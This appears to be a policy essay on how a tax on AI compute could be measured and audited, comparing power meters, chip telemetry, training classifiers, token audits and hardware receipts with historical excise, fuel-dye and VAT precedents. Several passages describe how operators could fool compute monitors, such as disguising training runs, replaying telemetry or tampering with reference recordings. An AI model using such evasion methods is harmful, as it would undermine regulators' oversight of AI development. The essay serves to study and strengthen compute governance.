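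Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter that nobody can tamper with. The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies, the place in memory where they sit and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these. It can declare a job that might plausibly have used a lot of energy, run the job cheaply, and spend the difference on undeclared work. The total on the meter still looks honest. The limit is

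hidden operations ≤ (D × (r₁ − r₀) + E) ÷ r₂.

Here D is the number of declared operations, and r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy each one could plausibly use. E is the uncertainty about energy used for cooling, idling and other overheads, and r₂ is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Hidden work must also fit into the machine time left over from declared work, so the smaller of the energy and time limits applies.

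On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case upper limit on the work an operator could hide from the meter was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. A real operator might not reach the limit, but a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 when the inspector had much more than a meter, including the ability to rerun the declared work under known operating conditions.

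An electricity tax return on its own is therefore weak evidence of how many operations a site performed. Number formats also affect the hardware estimate. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so an auditor who assumes the wrong format may misestimate the peak speed, and with it the total number of operations, by a factor of two.

### Counters on the chip

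Modern accelerators contain counters that track how hard each part of the chip is working, and software on the server can read them without slowing the job down. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, built a measure of utilisation from two of these readings:

utilisation ≈ share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are busy × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

The matrix units do nearly all the arithmetic in AI work. The measure needs no information about the model, so an auditor with no right to see the code could use it. In controlled tests, it came within 2 percentage points of the utilisation calculated from the known arithmetic, after a correction for the padding that chips add to awkwardly sized calculations. If it were as accurate in the example, an auditor could narrow the range from 3.6–6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 4.6–5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

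Agreement was weaker in production, where the correlation between the chip measure and the figures from the jobs' own software was 0.78 across 608 training jobs on H100s. Some of the errors were in the software. For one job on 288 chips, it reported a utilisation of 54 per cent, among the best in the fleet, while the chips' counters showed 26 per cent. The software had unintentionally overstated utilisation because its formula had not been updated to match the model's design. Only about a fifth of the workloads in the clusters reported a figure from their own software.

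The operator's own software reads the counters, which weakens them as tax evidence. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could report readings it never took, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. Telemetry is therefore better evidence about a cloud provider's customer, who does not control the provider's monitoring, than about a developer that runs its own servers.

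### What a compute provider can infer

Heim and colleagues sort a compute provider's records partly by how easily a customer could distort them. Customers can fake much of their identifying information, such as an address or the location of their connection, but would find it very difficult or impossible to change the billing record of which chips they rented and for how long. Providers also log power use and the traffic between machines, and some log how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer could distort those logs by rewriting its job, but the job would probably run more slowly. Providers do not normally inspect the code or the training data.

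The bill alone gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. A customer who rented the 20,000 chips in the example for 69 days cannot have performed more than 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on them. Readings from the chips give a closer estimate of how many operations the customer performed, although some of those may have been for other jobs. The network layout narrows the estimate further, because two machines that cannot communicate quickly are unlikely to have shared a training run.

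The provider can look at patterns of chip use and data traffic to find out what type of work a customer ran. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns that reflect how the developer had divided up the model, and little data would pass to or from the internet. A service that answers customers' questions, by contrast, needs outside traffic constantly. Six commercial providers interviewed by Heim and colleagues said that companies like theirs often collect this kind of information already, to make their services run better.

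Heim and colleagues propose that providers ask their largest customers to declare what they are running. Software would check the declarations against the logs, and staff would investigate doubtful cases, much as tax offices handle returns. But a tax office could not simply adopt the provider's conclusions. Heim and colleagues reviewed earlier research in which classifiers were about 95 per cent accurate, mostly on jobs that the researchers had run themselves on a few types of hardware. They thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

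The provider's independence matters as much as its accuracy. Its log is an independent check on the tax return if the customer owes the tax, but not if the provider does, because the provider then produces both the log and the return.

### Tests of telling training from inference

Researchers ran much harder tests of this kind of classification in 2026, including some against operators who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other work on nine types of chip, from a laptop part to the B200, a recent data-centre model. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It mislabelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training, so a provider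 that checked 10,000 non-training jobs would wrongly flag about 300.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training data. It still detected most of them, but accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The result also depends on hardware that stops the operator from changing the readings.

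Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that dependence by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, an accelerator newer than the H100. They took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updated the parameters. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent compared with ordinary full training. The disguise that was hardest to detect combined long stretches of inference with updates to a small set of added parameters. The classifier detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and a rule designed specifically to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

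A classifier of this kind has to learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes software that learns only what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything else. This is closer to auditing a tax return, which starts from the taxpayer's own declaration. On 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among declared inference on a test day, usually within about three seconds.

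The method fails badly if the operator tampers with the reference recordings of declared work. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed one type of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. A test with openly declared training did not reveal the problem either, because the monitor still detected that training. An inspector would therefore have to control what ran during the recording as well as own the probe.

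These experiments used one or a few chips, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. A tax office is unlikely to put a probe on each of 20,000 chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked instead for a sign of training in the power supply of a whole facility. About once a second, the chips in a large training run go through a cycle of calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Software that tracked this cycle as it sped up and slowed down detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

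Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the software, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used this method. In small-scale training, the method also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. However, all of the power data was simulated, and the software would also flag other equipment with a similar rhythm.

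A meter has to take at least two readings a second to detect the rhythm in power use. Virginia's electricity tax needs only a monthly total, which doesn't show that rhythm. If an electricity tax gave officials the right to install their own meter on the main supply, that right could be far more useful to a safety overseer than the kilowatt-hours reported on the tax return.

These tests label a run but don't measure its size, so an auditor would combine the label with the chip-hours from the bill. The label may become harder to apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference could look more alike as their designs converge. Erben and colleagues note that some newer training methods, such as self-play, consist largely of inference-style computing. For example, a lab that has a model attempt millions of problems and then trains on the best answers will spend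 much of the run on computing that looks like serving customers.

### Counting tokens

The company that sells access to a model counts the tokens, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the count. The count depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokeniser can often split the same sentence in several valid ways, and the same meaning may take many more tokens in one language than in another.

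Many of the tokens an AI model generates never leave the company that runs it. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only a summary of these steps. OpenAI and Google state in their documentation that they also bill for the hidden tokens. These tokens often account for most of the bill.

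Researchers have mostly studied misreported token counts as a consumer problem, in which a provider claims more tokens than it used. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this token inflation and argues that an audit should check whether the reported number is reasonable for the question and answer, and whether the hidden tokens contributed to the result.

*CoIn* (2025) describes one such audit. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and arranges the fingerprints in a hash tree, in which one short code at the top depends on every entry below it. An outside auditor can then check the count without reading the reasoning. A second test compares the fingerprints for relevance, to catch providers that pad the reasoning with filler. In experiments, the audit's success rate in detecting inflated counts reached up to 94.7 per cent. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden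 Tokens* instead estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and the visible answer. *Token Inflation* (2026) argues that audits like these check only stand-ins for computing and cannot establish how much computing took place.

A tax office is more likely to face an undercount than an overcount, and a method that detects invented tokens does not necessarily detect missing ones. A provider could build a valid hash tree for four-fifths of its tokens and leave out the rest. Estimating the number of tokens from the question and answer might work better because it doesn't depend on the provider's list, but the estimate would have to be accurate enough to reveal undercounts, which its designers were not testing for.

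### The three-stage token audit

Irwin and colleagues design their audit to counter under-reporting. It has three stages, and an auditor moves to the next stage only if the previous one has failed.

1. In the black-box audit, the tax authority compares the AI company's return with the compute provider's token log. The auditor sees what goes into the model and what comes out, but not its inner workings.
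2. The norm tax comes next, based on the average number of tokens that this type of model uses each time it runs. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date and set separate ones for different languages.
3. As a last resort, the law would require the company to show outside auditors how the model generates its text, so that they could confirm the count directly. This is the white-box audit.

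Irwin and colleagues admit that an authority would need white-box audits for now, because the first two stages remain unsolved. These audits are the scheme's last resort, but they are the only part that could work today. The researchers also expect them to be the hardest part to put into law, because companies will object to revealing their intellectual property.

The black-box stage is hard to apply when a compute provider rents out bare machines, because the provider does not normally inspect what the customer's software is doing and so has no token log to compare. Irwin and colleagues would require providers to collect token data in a way that protects privacy. A cloud company that sells a model through its own service already counts the tokens, but its log is meant to be independent of the seller, and in this case the company is the seller.

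The norm tax requires the auditor to know which model produced an answer. Irwin and colleagues worry about companies that secretly substitute a cheap model for an expensive one, which would overcharge the customer and base the tax on the wrong norm. To detect the switch, they suggest watermarks (statistical patterns in the text that identify the model) and secure hardware, but present both as research still to be done.

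Even when the commission uses the average for the right model, its estimate can be far from the true count. Suppose the lab in Virginia that sold 10 trillion tokens in a month for $30 million handled a billion requests of 10,000 tokens each, while the official norm for that kind of model was 2,000. Under a 10 per cent token tax, the lab would owe $3 million on a correct count but $600,000 on the norm. A company with unusually many tokens per request would therefore pay less if the auditors could not verify its count. Such a return would give an overseer the number of requests and the name of the model, but its token figure would only be the number of requests multiplied by the commission's average.

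Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on FLOP may be easier to audit, but they prefer to tax tokens because tokens follow the economic value of AI more closely. If a company halves the operations needed to generate 1,000 tokens, the FLOP tax on those tokens falls by half while the token tax stays the same. This makes a token tax less useful to an overseer who wants to know how much computing took place, because the token count would also stay the same if the operations behind each token doubled.

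### Chips that certify their own use

Most of these difficulties would shrink if a chip could produce a count its owner could not alter. Some hardware already does part of this. The H100 and many data-centre processors include a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data private and can issue a signed statement about what ran there. Checking such a statement from a distance is called remote attestation. Heim and colleagues explain that a customer could use it to prove one fact about a job to a provider or regulator without revealing anything else. In 2024 they found that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in commercial operation.

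Irwin and colleagues want to extend the idea to tokens, with the hardware confirming the count as the model produces its answer. They leave open how much this would slow the model down and whether it would work at scale. To measure FLOP, a chip would need built-in meters for clock cycles or another sign of activity, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

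Secure meters on 20,000 chips would not show which operations belonged to which model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to solve this by adding a secure processor to each accelerator. Whenever a chip passed on an intermediate result, its processor would attach a receipt for the operations that went into it, and the next chip's processor would add its own. After training, an auditor could trace the receipts back to the random numbers the model started from and add up the operations without counting any twice. This would give a FLOP total for one finished model, which electricity and cloud bills do not provide.

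*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a developer might cheat such a system. A developer with its own data centre could say that 80 per cent of its compute was for inference while the whole site worked on one training run. It could also pass off one long run as several, or load a half-trained model from one cluster into another as ordinary data to restart the count from zero. To guard against this last trick, the log would record the amount of all data from outside and a hash of it, a short code that identifies the exact contents. An auditor who later suspected a link between two runs could look for a matching hash. The log would take up only roughly 30 megabytes for a million separate sources.

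The receipts exist only as a design. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant connections and certified monitoring software such readings depend on did not yet exist. Accelerators already in use in data centres also lack receipt processors. A compute tax starting in the next few years would have to rely on chip-hours from bills and inventories, and on any sensors the law allowed inspectors to clamp on to the cables.

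## Excise and fuel taxes as precedents

Governments have often begun taxing a good before they could measure it well. They usually charge excise by the gallon, the pound or some other physical unit, so tax offices have to know how much each firm makes. Makers of whisky, tobacco and road fuel could reduce their tax by understating the amount, and governments responded by developing measuring instruments and inspections. That response is the closest historical test of whether a compute tax would get the missing compute meters built.

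### How an excise works

An excise office tries to track a good from production until someone pays the tax on it. In nineteenth-century Britain, a distiller needed a licence and had to declare every still, vat and pipe on the premises before making anything. Excise officers could enter the distillery and check the declaration against the equipment there.

Spirit leaving the still ran through a spirit safe, a glass-fronted brass box that the excise officer kept locked. The distiller could see and test the spirit inside the box but could not draw any off. After the officer measured it, the spirit went in casks to a bonded warehouse with two locks, one for the owner and one for the excise. The tax fell due only when a cask left. The officer also kept a stock account, adding what came in to the opening stock and subtracting what went out to calculate how much should be there. If more was missing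 than evaporation could explain, the owner owed tax on the difference.

Officers also estimated the output from the raw material. Fermentation turns sugar into alcohol, which makes the liquid, called wash, less dense. An officer measured the density before and after, in degrees that were each a thousandth of the density of water. Under the Spirits Act of 1880, every 100 gallons of wash should yield one gallon of spirit at a standard strength for each five degrees that the density fell. If 10,000 gallons of wash fell from 1,055 degrees to 1,005, the expected output was

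(10,000 ÷ 100) × (50 ÷ 5) = 1,000 gallons.

Excise officers made two estimates of a distillery's output, one of them from the half-finished spirit, and the distiller paid tax on the Highest of the two estimates and the actual output. A distiller who siphoned off spirit before it reached the safe therefore still owed tax on it. The European Commission lets AI developers choose between two ways of estimating the compute used in a training run. A tax office would do better to follow the distillery rule by requiring both estimates and taxing the higher one.

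### The hydrometer and the laboratory

Britain's excise office had few of these tools at the start. Parliament first taxed spirits in 1643, when people judged their strength by crude tests such as checking whether gunpowder wetted with the spirit would still light. Strength mattered because a distiller could dilute one gallon of strong spirit into two gallons of weak spirit after the officer left.

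A hydrometer solves this problem. It is a float that sinks deeper in stronger spirit, because alcohol is lighter than water. Parliament gave legal force to Clarke's hydrometer in 1787, but it was not accurate enough, so the government asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, for help. Charles Blagden and George Gilpin weighed mixtures of alcohol and water at many temperatures and published tables of the results in the 1790s. The government then held a competition between instrument makers, and in 1816 Parliament adopted the winning hydrometer, by Bartholomew Sikes. It remained the official instrument until 1980.

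Excise officers used a measuring rod to find the number of gallons of spirits and a hydrometer to work out how much alcohol they contained. An auditor would similarly need to know the chips' utilisation to convert the chip-hours on a cloud bill into FLOP.

The office's staff grew too, from about 1,200 in 1690 to nearly 5,000 in the 1780s. Recruits had to learn the arithmetic of measuring casks and vats, and the office moved officers between districts so they would not become too friendly with traders. In 1842 it opened a chemical laboratory, because tobacco sellers were padding taxed leaf with sugar and other untaxed substances. George Phillips, the excise officer who ran it, arranged for younger officers to study chemistry at University College London.

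That laboratory later worked for a safety regulator. The Sale of Food and Drugs Act of 1875 let courts send disputed food samples to the tax chemists, who by then belonged to the Inland Revenue. Local food analysts often complained that the tax chemists were too lenient, but Parliament was able to use a trained laboratory that already existed inside the tax office. This step, the fourth link in the argument from tax to oversight, took 33 years and a separate law.

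The instrument took even longer. The state collected money from spirits for 144 years before any hydrometer had legal force.

Officials also tried taxing spirits without measuring output. From 1786, distillers in the Scottish Lowlands paid a yearly licence fee based on the size of the still, on the assumption that a still of a given size could make only so much spirit in a year. The distillers got around this limit by rebuilding their stills wide and shallow, so that they could boil and empty them in minutes. Parliament raised the fee from £1 10s per gallon of capacity in 1786 to £54 in 1797 and eventually went back to taxing the spirit.

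An annual tax on AI chips would work like the still licence. Pedersen and colleagues found that large training clusters inside Nvidia ran at about 20 per cent of peak speed on average, so some owners could double their computing without buying more chips. The tax office would have an accurate list of chips, but its estimate of their output would become less accurate over time.

### Red diesel

The best measurements of how well excise controls work come from the United States, which taxes diesel burned on the road but not the nearly identical oil that heats houses. Drivers could evade the tax by running their lorries on heating oil. Because the two fuels looked the same, inspectors could not detect the fraud by sampling a lorry's tank and had to trace invoices to prove it.

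In October 1993, federal rules began requiring red dye in untaxed diesel at the point of distribution. Inspectors could then identify untaxed diesel in a lorry's tank by the colour of a sample. The driver or owner faced a penalty of $1,000 or $10 a gallon, whichever was more. Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, compared fuel sales before and after the change. Sales of taxed diesel rose by 26 per cent, and sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. If lorries burned as much fuel after the change as before, about a fifth of their diesel (0.26 ÷ 1.26) had been untaxed.

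Two other rules changed at almost the same time. In October 1993, an environmental rule cut the sulphur allowed in road diesel, and the dye also marked fuel that failed the new limit. In January 1994, the federal government moved collection of its diesel tax up to the distribution terminal. National sales figures alone can't separate the dye's effect from the effects of these changes. But Marion and Muehlegger found that the effect on sales was larger in states with higher fuel taxes and in states where audits probably cost more, as one would expect if the dye was stopping fraud. They also found that heating oil sales responded less to temperature before the dye was introduced than afterwards. Households buy more heating oil when it is cold, so the weaker response was a sign that much of the oil was going into lorries.

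The dye also made it possible to estimate how much revenue the state had been losing to evasion. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that before 1993, a 10 per cent rise in the tax rate increased revenue by only 6 per cent, and would have increased it by 8.5 per cent without evasion. That loss gave the government good reason to pay for dye and roadside inspectors.

Evaders adapted by switching to substitutes that were not dyed. In an earlier version of the study, Marion and Muehlegger found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel rose after untaxed diesel was dyed red. Congress extended the dye rule to kerosene in 1998 and moved the tax on jet fuel up the supply chain to the terminal in 2005.

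### Why the terminal matters

Refineries send fuel by pipeline, ship or barge to terminals, the tank farms where lorries load for local delivery. The US has roughly 1,300 terminals and more than 100,000 filling stations, so collecting the tax at the terminal leaves far fewer firms to audit. Before collection moved to the terminal, criminals sold fuel on paper through a string of shell companies. One company would falsely invoice the fuel as tax-paid, keep the tax and disappear before an auditor arrived.

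In simple economic models, it makes no difference who hands over a tax. A wholesaler who must pay 20 cents a gallon raises the wholesale price by the same amount that the retailer would add at the pump if the retailer owed the tax. *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016) tested this on state diesel taxes, which states collected at different points in the supply chain. Some states also changed the collection point over time. When states moved collection up the chain from retailers, substantially more of the tax was passed on to drivers. States also raised more revenue by collecting from wholesalers than from retailers.

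Kopczuk and colleagues think evasion is the likely explanation. A retailer who doesn't pay the tax can undercut one who does, which holds down everyone's prices. A wholesaler has fewer chances to evade the tax, so drivers pay the full amount at the pump. This evidence is indirect, since the study uses data on prices and revenue rather than on fraud. But it supports collecting a compute tax from a few large compute providers rather than from thousands of companies that sell AI products.

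Terminal operators also supply the records, through a US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reporting system called ExSTARS, which industry and government designed together after the fuel frauds of the 1980s and 1990s. Each month, they report everything that enters or leaves their tanks. Pipeline, ship and barge operators file their own reports of what they delivered and collected. According to the IRS's *What is ExSTARS?*, terminal operators must report all liquid products, including untaxed ones. Otherwise an operator could hide missing diesel by calling it something else.

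The IRS's *Terminal Operator Report* (2004) is a stock account like the distillery officer's. The operator of a fuel terminal enters the stock at the start of the month and adds the month's receipts to get the total gallons available. The operator must also report who removed fuel and reconcile the account for each product.

The IRS's *Excise Summary Terminal Activity Reporting System (ExSTARS) Coordinator Procedures* (2023) describes the controls around the form. A terminal must register and pass an inspection before it gets a control number, with another inspection if it changes hands. Analysts compare the monthly reports with the quarterly tax returns and refer large differences to examiners. An operator that fails to file, or files wrong information, can face a penalty and lose its approved status. Companies can also let state tax offices see their reports, and many states use them to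 track fuel across their borders.

ExSTARS covers only part of the supply chain. The IRS created control numbers for ethanol and biodiesel plants but has not required those plants to file reports. ExSTARS also stops tracking fuel once a lorry has left the terminal, and enforcement after that point relies on the dye.

This takes a lot of paperwork. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request on Carrier Summary Report* (2026), the IRS estimates that companies file 544,380 of these reports and extension requests a year and spend about 2.5 million hours on them, the working time of more than 1,200 full-time employees.

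### From gallons to miles

Electric cars avoid this whole system because their energy does not pass through a fuel terminal, nobody can dye electricity, and a household meter does not separate the car's use from the rest of the home's. Fuel tax revenue is already falling in Oregon, which relies on a tax of 40 cents a gallon for much of its road money. It fell by 2.2 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. *As predicted, ODOT sees drop in gas tax revenue* (Lerten, 2026) reports that officials attribute this to more efficient cars and to people using less fuel while prices were high. *Total State Highway Fund revenue drops* (Oregon Department of Transportation, 2026) puts the fall in the whole road fund at $32 million and the projected gap for 2027 to 2029 at $240 million.

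Congress set the federal petrol tax at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993 and has not raised it since. Nelson and Rowangould (2026), in *Evaluating Federal Electric Vehicle Fee Equity and Highway Trust Fund Revenue*, used registration and mileage records for every vehicle in Vermont and found that inflation had done more than electric cars to reduce the tax's real value there. A compute tax set at a fixed amount per chip-hour or per token would also lose value unless the law raised the rate with inflation.

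Governments have two main ways to replace the fuel tax for electric cars, and they produce very different records. Congress is considering a flat fee of $130 a year, according to Scripps News' *Congress considers new $130 annual fee for electric vehicles* (2026). A petrol car that does 25 miles to the gallon would have to drive nearly 18,000 miles to pay that much federal tax, and Nelson and Rowangould found that 80 per cent of Vermont's petrol and diesel vehicle owners pay less. The flat fee needs no meter, so its records would show that someone owns an electric car but not how much they drive it.

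The alternative is to charge by distance, as Oregon's OReGO programme has done for volunteers since 2015. The state can charge by mileage alone, but it needs a car's location to exempt miles driven in other states or on private land. An early trial with GPS drew complaints about privacy, and the state later let drivers choose a device without it. Those drivers pay for every mile, wherever they drive. Drivers who choose GPS get their exempt miles deducted, and Oregon law requires the state and its contractors to destroy the location records within 30 days of settling the bill, unless the driver agrees to let them keep the records.

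Electric-car drivers in Oregon will have to pay hundreds of dollars in new charges from 2027. The Corvallis Advocate's *Large Corporate Fleets, Amazon, Exempt from Oregon’s New EV Road Fees* (2026) reports that big company fleets will be exempt, so records from these charges will leave out some of the heaviest road users.

From 1 April 2028, the UK plans to charge owners of electric cars 3p a mile and owners of plug-in hybrids 1.5p. Pitts's *Response to the Consultation on the Introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty* describes the government's proposal to collect the charge through the existing vehicle-tax system, using odometer readings. Driving an electric car 8,000 miles a year would cost £240 in tax, roughly half the fuel duty on the same distance in a petrol car. The government expects fuel duty to fall to near zero by 2050, according to Zemo's *Government confirms plans to introduce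 eVED from April 2028* (2026).

An odometer shows how far a car has gone but not where. In July 2026, after a consultation that drew 5,133 responses, the UK government confirmed the rates and decided to charge for miles driven abroad as well, according to the vehicle-leasing trade body BVRLA (2026). Exempting foreign miles would have required some record of where the car had been. The UK accepted a less accurate tax base, and Oregon destroys the location data it collects, so neither system would help an official who wanted to know where people drive.

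For spirits and diesel, by contrast, the tax office kept adding instruments and reports. The difference seems to depend on how much evasion a simple measurement allows. Measuring casks and checking invoices left a lot of tax uncollected, while an odometer is probably accurate enough for a mileage charge. If the chip-hours on a bill were also accurate enough for a compute tax, the tax office would have little reason to ask what each job was for.

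### Finding a terminal for compute

A compute tax would need a collection point equivalent to the fuel terminal. The most obvious candidate is the maker or importer of AI chips, since Nvidia dominates the design of data-centre GPUs and very few firms would have to pay. Unlike fuel, however, a chip can be used repeatedly for years after it is sold. A tax on its sale would therefore resemble the Scottish still licence and would produce records of the equipment rather than its output.

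A data centre is closer to a fuel terminal, because it supplies computing to customers as a terminal supplies fuel. The terminal operator reports each removal of fuel, but the tax usually falls on the company that owns the fuel in the tank. Likewise, a compute provider could report the chip-hours that each AI lab used, and the lab could owe the tax. The provider's report and the lab's tax return would then have to agree, which is the principle behind invoice matching in VAT.

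The stock account also works for compute, with one change. Chip-hours can't be stored, so the account has to start from capacity and explain what happened to all of it. The Virginia lab from the earlier example, which has 30,000 accelerators, might report the figures in the right-hand column for a 30-day month.

| Line | Fuel terminal | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 2.0 million gallons in stock + 9.0 million received = 11.0 million | 30,000 chips × 720 hours = 21.6 million chip-hours |
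| Used | 8.5 million gallons loaded on to lorries | 14.4 million chip-hours of training and 5.2 million of inference |
| Left over | 2.5 million gallons | 2.0 million idle chip-hours |
| Check | Measure the fuel in the tanks | Compare the idle hours with power and activity logs |

A terminal inspector can measure the tanks at the end of the month to check that they hold 2.5 million gallons, but an idle chip-hour leaves nothing to measure. If the lab had secretly used those 2.0 million hours for training at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would have performed about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly six times what the larger Thomson model took. The only evidence would be logs, and the lab would control most of them.

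Some terminal operators own the fuel in their tanks and so report on themselves, as a lab with its own data centre would. The IRS addresses this by requiring pipeline and barge operators to report separately. For the lab, the nearest equivalents would be its chip supplier and its power utility, which could confirm how many chips it had and roughly how hard it ran them. Neither could confirm how the lab divided the hours between jobs, whereas a pipeline company knows exactly which product it delivered.

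### Finding a dye and a meter

Dyeing fuel is useful only where the law taxes one use and exempts another. A compute tax might exempt scientific computing, or tax training but not inference. An operator would then want to pass off taxed work as exempt, just as truckers burned untaxed heating oil. Red dye works because the supplier adds it before the fuel reaches anyone who wants to cheat, it stays in the fuel, and an inspector can see it at once.

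Classifiers that tell training from inference lack the advantages of fuel dye. They can only estimate what a job is while it runs, and a lab can evade them by disguising training in an unfamiliar way. A closer equivalent to dye would be a physical limit that the manufacturer builds into exempt chips. For example, chips sold untaxed for small-scale inference might lack the fast networking that a large training run needs. An inspector could identify these chips by model number, as a fuel inspector identifies untaxed fuel by colour. Labs might respond by training across slower connections, as truckers responded to the dye by buying kerosene, and legislators would then have to amend the law.

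The best candidate for a sealed meter is the secure processor that would issue receipts for a chip's operations. Like the spirit safe, it would sit where the output appears and let the owner work without being able to alter the count. But the receipt system is only a design, whereas the spirit safe was a simple locked box with a window. In the meantime, an inspector could put a sensor on the power cables. Like the officer's measurement of the wash, its readings would be independent of the owner but only an indirect sign of the output.

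Excise officers also had powers that did not depend on technology. They could enter a distillery, their approval was required before it could operate, and its owner had to pay tax on any shortfall he could not explain. A compute tax could adopt similar rules immediately, requiring large data centres to register and pass an inspection, and taxing unexplained chip-hours as if they had been used for training. Honest operators would then have a reason to keep good logs, because the logs would lower their tax bills.

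### Equal compute, unequal risk

One gallon of diesel is much the same as another, so the tax office needs to know only the quantity to calculate the fuel tax. Governments generally don't ask it to check how the fuel is used. Similarly, it can collect excises on spirits and tobacco without knowing who will consume them. Even where Congress has used taxes mainly to control a dangerous good, as with firearms and narcotics, the law could name the good and an official could recognise it.

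The quantity of compute is far less informative. Two labs that each reported a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would owe the same tax and file almost the same return, even if one had trained a weather model and the other a model that can break into computer networks. A tax that applied only above a minimum amount of compute would also miss small biological models that may be risky.

Fuel is used up when it burns, so a record of the gallons covers most of what there is to know about it. A trained model can be copied, modified and used long after its training run, so a tax record of that run would not show someone misusing the model years later on a rented machine.

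Mileage charges raise the same problem in another form. Chip-hours are like the miles a driver covers, with the purpose of a job corresponding to the route. A lab would defend its code and data as trade secrets at least as hard as drivers have defended their privacy. A tax office that charged by the chip-hour could agree not to ask what a job was for without losing revenue.

The tobacco laboratory is the exception. Its chemists learned what was in tobacco because the contents affected the tax, and courts could later use their skills to judge food. A compute tax would give officials a similar reason to examine a model only if the tax owed depended on what the model could do, for instance through a lower rate for models that passed a safety test. None of the federal proposals from Wyden, Salinas, Sanders, Casar and Kelly sets its rate that way.

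## VAT and third-party reports as precedents

An excise officer had to measure a distiller's output himself, because nobody else who knew the amount had a reason to report it. VAT (value-added tax) gives the customer a reason to keep a record of what the supplier sold. The number of countries with a VAT rose from 47 in 1990 to more than 140. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz 2015) attributes part of this growth to a belief that the tax leaves a paper trail. The United States has no national VAT, so an American compute tax would have to copy the method rather than use an existing system.

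### A chain of invoices

A firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases, and sends the difference to the government. To subtract the tax on a purchase, it needs the supplier's invoice.

Suppose a country has a 20 per cent VAT. A chipmaker with no taxable purchases sells $100 million of accelerators to a compute provider. The provider sells $150 million of computing time to an AI lab, and the lab sells $220 million of access to its model.

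| Sale | VAT charged | Credit for VAT on purchases | Seller pays | What the invoice might list | Record to match it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, $100 million | $20 million | None | $20 million | Chip models and quantities | The compute provider's claim for credit |
| Computing time, $150 million | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million | Type of chip and chip-hours | The lab's claim for credit |
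| Model access, $220 million | $44 million | $30 million | $14 million | Tokens or subscriptions | Claims by business customers, but none by consumers |

The three payments total $44 million, or 20 per cent of the final $220 million. A sales tax charged only on model access would raise the same amount but would not create matching records of the first two sales.

If the compute provider reported only $120 million of its sales, it would save $6 million in tax. The lab would still claim credit for the tax on the full $150 million, so a tax office that compared the two sets of records would find the missing $6 million. The provider could ask the lab to accept invoices for $120 million, but the lab would then lose $6 million of credit. Together, the two firms would gain nothing by hiding part of the sale, unless the lab could also hide some of its own sales to consumers. As Pomeranz explains,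 collusion has to start with a firm that can evade tax alone, and it then spreads up the chain.

Sanders's bill would also make large buyers report what they spend on AI hardware and services. But they would get no tax credit for reporting, so they would have less reason than a VAT-registered buyer to insist on an accurate invoice.

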